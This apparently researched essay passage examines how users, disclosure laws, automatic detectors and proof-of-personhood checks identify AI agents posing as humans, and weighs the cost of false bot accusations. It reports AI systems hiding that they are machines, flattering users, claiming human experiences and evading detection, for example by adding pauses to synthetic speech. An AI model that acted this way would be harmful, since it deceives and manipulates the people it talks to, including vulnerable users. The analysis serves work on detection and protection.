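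Over the year, the odds that the community would call a real item AI-generated rose by about 16% a month. The rate at which it correctly identified AI-generated items seems to have risen at a similar pace, so overall accuracy did not clearly change. The community seems to have become more inclined to call items AI-generated without getting better at telling them from real ones.

Checks of Twitter accounts show a pattern similar to the forum's. In the Botometer logs, accounts that at least five people checked on one day scored as more bot-like than other checked accounts. But across all checked accounts, Elmas found a rank correlation of only 0.05 between the number of checks and the score, partly because most accounts were checked only once.

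Neither kind of crowd exists in a support chat or a romance scam, where only one person sees the conversation. A platform can pool reports from different people who met the same account, but each of them must first become suspicious on their own.

### The cost of false accusations

At the group-chat rates, if 5% of partners were machines, users would wrongly accuse about 17 people for every machine they identified. An accusation does not harm an AI agent, and its operator can open another account, but a wrongly accused person may lose a match, a customer or a place in a discussion.

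Many users who accuse others of being bots may not mean it literally. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, collected English-language Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 and found over 9 million in which one user accused another of being a bot. The words most closely associated with "bot" in these replies included "software", "script" and "machine" up to 2016, and "troll", "idiot" and "moron" from 2017. By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest topics that drew accusations were political, and in a sample of American users, people who accused each other over such topics were mostly on opposite political sides.

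Accusations became a poorer guide to automation as the meaning of "bot" changed. Among 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly called bots, the number of accusers correlated weakly with the Botometer score before 2017 (0.23) and hardly at all afterwards (0.08). Botometer makes mistakes, so the true relationship could be stronger. But political opponents have a shared reason to accuse the same person, whatever they believe about automation, so their accusations are not independent. If a platform banned every account with enough accusers, organised groups could then silence people.

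*That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026) analyzes 25 million comments posted between 2023 and 2026 on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Among accusations that a comment was AI-written, the share using a pejorative label rose more than tenfold, and "slop" accounted for 94% of those labels. The study also compared human comments that drew accusations with similar ones that did not. Features that statistically separate AI text from human text did not predict which human comments drew accusations.

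One explanation for accusations of AI use is that accusers are policing who belongs in the discussion, so better detection technology would not stop them. This probably goes too far for sincere accusers, who might withdraw a charge if they could reliably check it. But it would explain why some accusations ignore obvious evidence. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes reviewers who applied the label to two books that cannot contain LLM-written text, apparently because they found the prose generic. Of 36 reviews with a codeable accusation, 7 gave no evidence, and only 4 relied mainly on AI output visible in the book.

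The risk of being mistaken for a machine isn't equal for everyone. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) addresses the problem for autistic people, whose ordinary style may lead others to doubt that they wrote their own words. People who write formally, use a translation tool or repeat a script at work may have similar trouble. They can't easily prove they are human by saying so or by writing more casually, because a machine can also claim to be human and operators tell their agents to sound casual.

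### Disclosure laws

A duty to disclose moves the burden of recognising a machine from the user to the people who build or run it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that interact directly with people. Providers must design these systems so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", clearly and no later than the first interaction. Some systems authorised by law to fight crime are exempt.

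The duty also does not apply where it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that the system is an AI. In van der Goot and colleagues' pizza experiment, 27% of participants took a simple, undisclosed chatbot for a human. A company that thinks its agent is obviously artificial could run a similar test before relying on this exception.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 50 applies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing several of the Act's deadlines. For Article 50, the proposal would give extra time only for a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, and only to systems already on the market. It did not change the date for the duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI system. National authorities enforce that duty, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual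 turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

California's Bolstering Online Transparency (BOT) Act, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. As passed, it forbids using a bot online to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the message's content in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The act sets no penalty of its own and gives users no specific right to sue, so enforcement depends on general laws such as the state's unfair competition law, under which public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation.

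*FEND* (Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva, 2026) cites the California and European laws as requiring automated callers to identify themselves. This is too broad for the California act as passed, which covers automated online accounts but not ordinary phone calls. The act also would not cover a bot that argues about social issues on a forum without selling anything or seeking votes. The European duty does not depend on the operator's purpose.

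A disclosure law can work even if no user notices a machine, because an authority can examine a company's agent or phone it as a customer. But operators have a motive to break the law, since disclosure can cut sales sharply, as it did in the loan calls. If authorities wait for complaints, enforcement again depends on users who notice, verify and report. Fraudsters are unlikely to comply. Once honest operators disclose, people may also take a lack of disclosure as evidence that they are talking to a human, which would help dishonest operators.

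Many people in the pizza experiment missed the disclosure, and even people who notice one may not change their behavior. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce its influence. Those labels disclosed advertising rather than the use of AI, but a small "AI" notice could be just as easy to ignore.

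### Automatic detection

Software can check every conversation with no fear of giving offence, but how well it works depends on the evidence it uses. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that seven chatbots tested in October identified just three AI participants across 98 tests. If each test included one AI participant, the hit rate was about 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 9%.

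A hit rate of 3% does not prove that the chatbots could not tell machines from people. If they also called 3% of humans AI, their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished the two, was zero. If they called only one human in 1,000 AI, their d′ was about 1.2, which means they had some ability to tell the two apart but rarely called anyone AI. Either way, a platform that relied on them at that threshold would miss nearly all machines.

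*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gives language models 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, each with one human and one AI witness. The model has to choose between the two, so a general reluctance to say "AI" can't lower its score.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples, like the one in the group chats, have done far better than the chatbots in Agarwal's report. Kumar and colleagues at Observe.AI ran a test on real phone calls. The company's voice agents phone people and must detect whether a person, a voicemail system, a recorded menu or an AI assistant has picked up. AI assistants answered 6.9% of calls in a random sample of 1,000.

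Acoustic measurements of the voice were of little use for detecting synthetic speech, because four of the five differed too much between two sets of human recordings. The timing of words worked much better, because people pause to think and breathe, while synthetic speech leaves shorter gaps. With a threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of humans, timing caught 77% of AI assistants. This corresponds to a d′ of about 2.4, and matching it would take about 420 independent judges from the group chats.

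The comparison makes the software look somewhat better than it is. Only 62 of the 481 people who answered said at least four words in their first turn, so the timing test left out everyone who just said "Hello?" The AI assistants also seem to have come from a single call-screening product, whose operator had no reason to hide that they were machines. An operator who wanted an assistant to pass as human could add pauses.

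The complete system, which also looks for recorded beeps and typical voicemail phrases, wrongly labelled 7 of 241 people (2.9%) as automated. It labelled only 16 of 35 AI assistants as AI, but labelled 18 as voicemail and one as a person, so it correctly identified 34 of 35 as machines. At those rates, if 5% of partners were machines, about 64% of the system's machine labels would be correct, compared with under 6% for people in the group chats.

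Bad software can be worse than people at telling humans from machines. With its default settings, the answering-machine detector in Asterisk, an open-source phone system, labelled 65.8% of live humans as machines. After Kumar and colleagues tuned it, it still mislabelled 29.8%. Its rules classify anyone who answers with more than a word or two as a recording. A phone company that used such a detector to block machines would cut off a large share of its customers.

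Warnings based on automatic detection might also protect people who would not notice a problem themselves. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a browser assistant that checks for manipulation by an openly identified AI. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, promoted brands or implied that it had human experiences. Participants could flag manipulative messages, but 80% never flagged one correctly. Those without the assistant followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. With warnings at the moment of manipulation, the rate fell to 53.7%, although participants did not flag significantly more messages.

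Participants can thus resist a machine's influence without reporting it. They flagged claims of human experience more often than any other tactic, in 14% of cases, but still followed 73.3% of the recommendations that accompanied those claims. The study did not conceal the AI, so warning a victim that a supposed friend is a machine could have a larger effect, or the victim could refuse to believe it.

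### Platform checks and proof of personhood

Platforms can also check accounts before they take part in any conversation. Reddit removed 21 of the Zurich team's 34 accounts within two weeks, but platforms have done worse in other tests. In *Social Media Bot Policies*, Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024) created accounts on eight platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, LinkedIn and X, and had a program post AI-generated content from them. None of the platforms stopped the bots. The researchers passed the sign-up checks by hand in a few hours, and they estimated that an operator could easily repeat this about a hundred times.

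The test was easier for the bots than a real deployment would be. The researchers posted harmless content and did not contact other users, and on Reddit the bot posted only in their own private forum, so platforms had little behaviour to examine and nobody had reason to complain. The result still shows that requiring an email address and an occasional puzzle will not keep out an operator willing to do a little manual work.

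Stronger checks require something that is harder to obtain in bulk. In 2023, X began testing a programme in New Zealand and the Philippines that made new users verify a phone number and pay $1 a year. The reference list of *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) cites a March 2026 Mint report that Reddit might soon ask to see users' faces to keep AI bots out.

Such checks are forms of proof of personhood, evidence that a real and preferably unique human controls an account. Their main drawback is the risk to privacy. People discuss abuse, illness or politics on Reddit partly because their accounts do not show their names. A face scan or identity document could link the account to the person, and a hack or a court order could expose that link. Some people also lack documents or a suitable phone, or have good reason not to trust the company that stores the scan.

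A better design would have an outside body, rather than the platform, verify each person once and issue a digital credential. The platform would learn only that the holder is human and has not already used the credential to open another account. Users would still have to trust the issuer, which would need a way to replace lost credentials without giving anyone two.

Even perfect proof of personhood can't stop a real person from letting an AI agent write every message, and the identity checks on survey platforms have the same limit. Scam compounds employ hundreds of real people who could do this. Proof of personhood is more useful against an operator who wants thousands of accounts, because each account would need a different willing human.

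### What users can still contribute

Users sometimes have evidence that no automatic check can use. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) lists the reasons people give for calling writing AI-generated, many in the jargon of Wikipedia editors. Some reasons concern a writer's history, such as a marked change in style or a sudden mass of new articles. Others are circular, such as "obvious" or "AI slop". A platform could ask users who file reports what changed or what the account did, which would help its staff tell the two kinds of reason apart.

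Some people who left feedback on Botometer described scripted private messages, which the service could not see, or several accounts acting together, which it did not compare. Users who know an account's owner could also point out when software has wrongly flagged it as a bot. Users matter even more on services such as WhatsApp, where encryption prevents the company from reading messages and the two parties may be the only ones who can examine the conversation.

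Even if users can sometimes spot a machine, they shouldn't necessarily be the main defence. An operator can find out which cues people rely on and remove them, or run the same agent on thousands of people until it reaches some who don't ask whether it is a machine. The people with most to lose may also be the least able to notice, like Wongbandue, who was confused after a stroke and took Meta's chatbot for a real woman. A platform that relies on its users' vigilance for safety fails these people first, and exposes everyone else to more accusations of being a machine.

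Users can also take precautions that work whether or not they can recognise a machine. Someone who gets a call that appears to be from their bank can hang up and ring the number on their card. Someone whose online friend recommends an investment can refuse to send money to anyone they have not met. These habits also protect against human fraudsters and don't require accusing anyone of being a bot.
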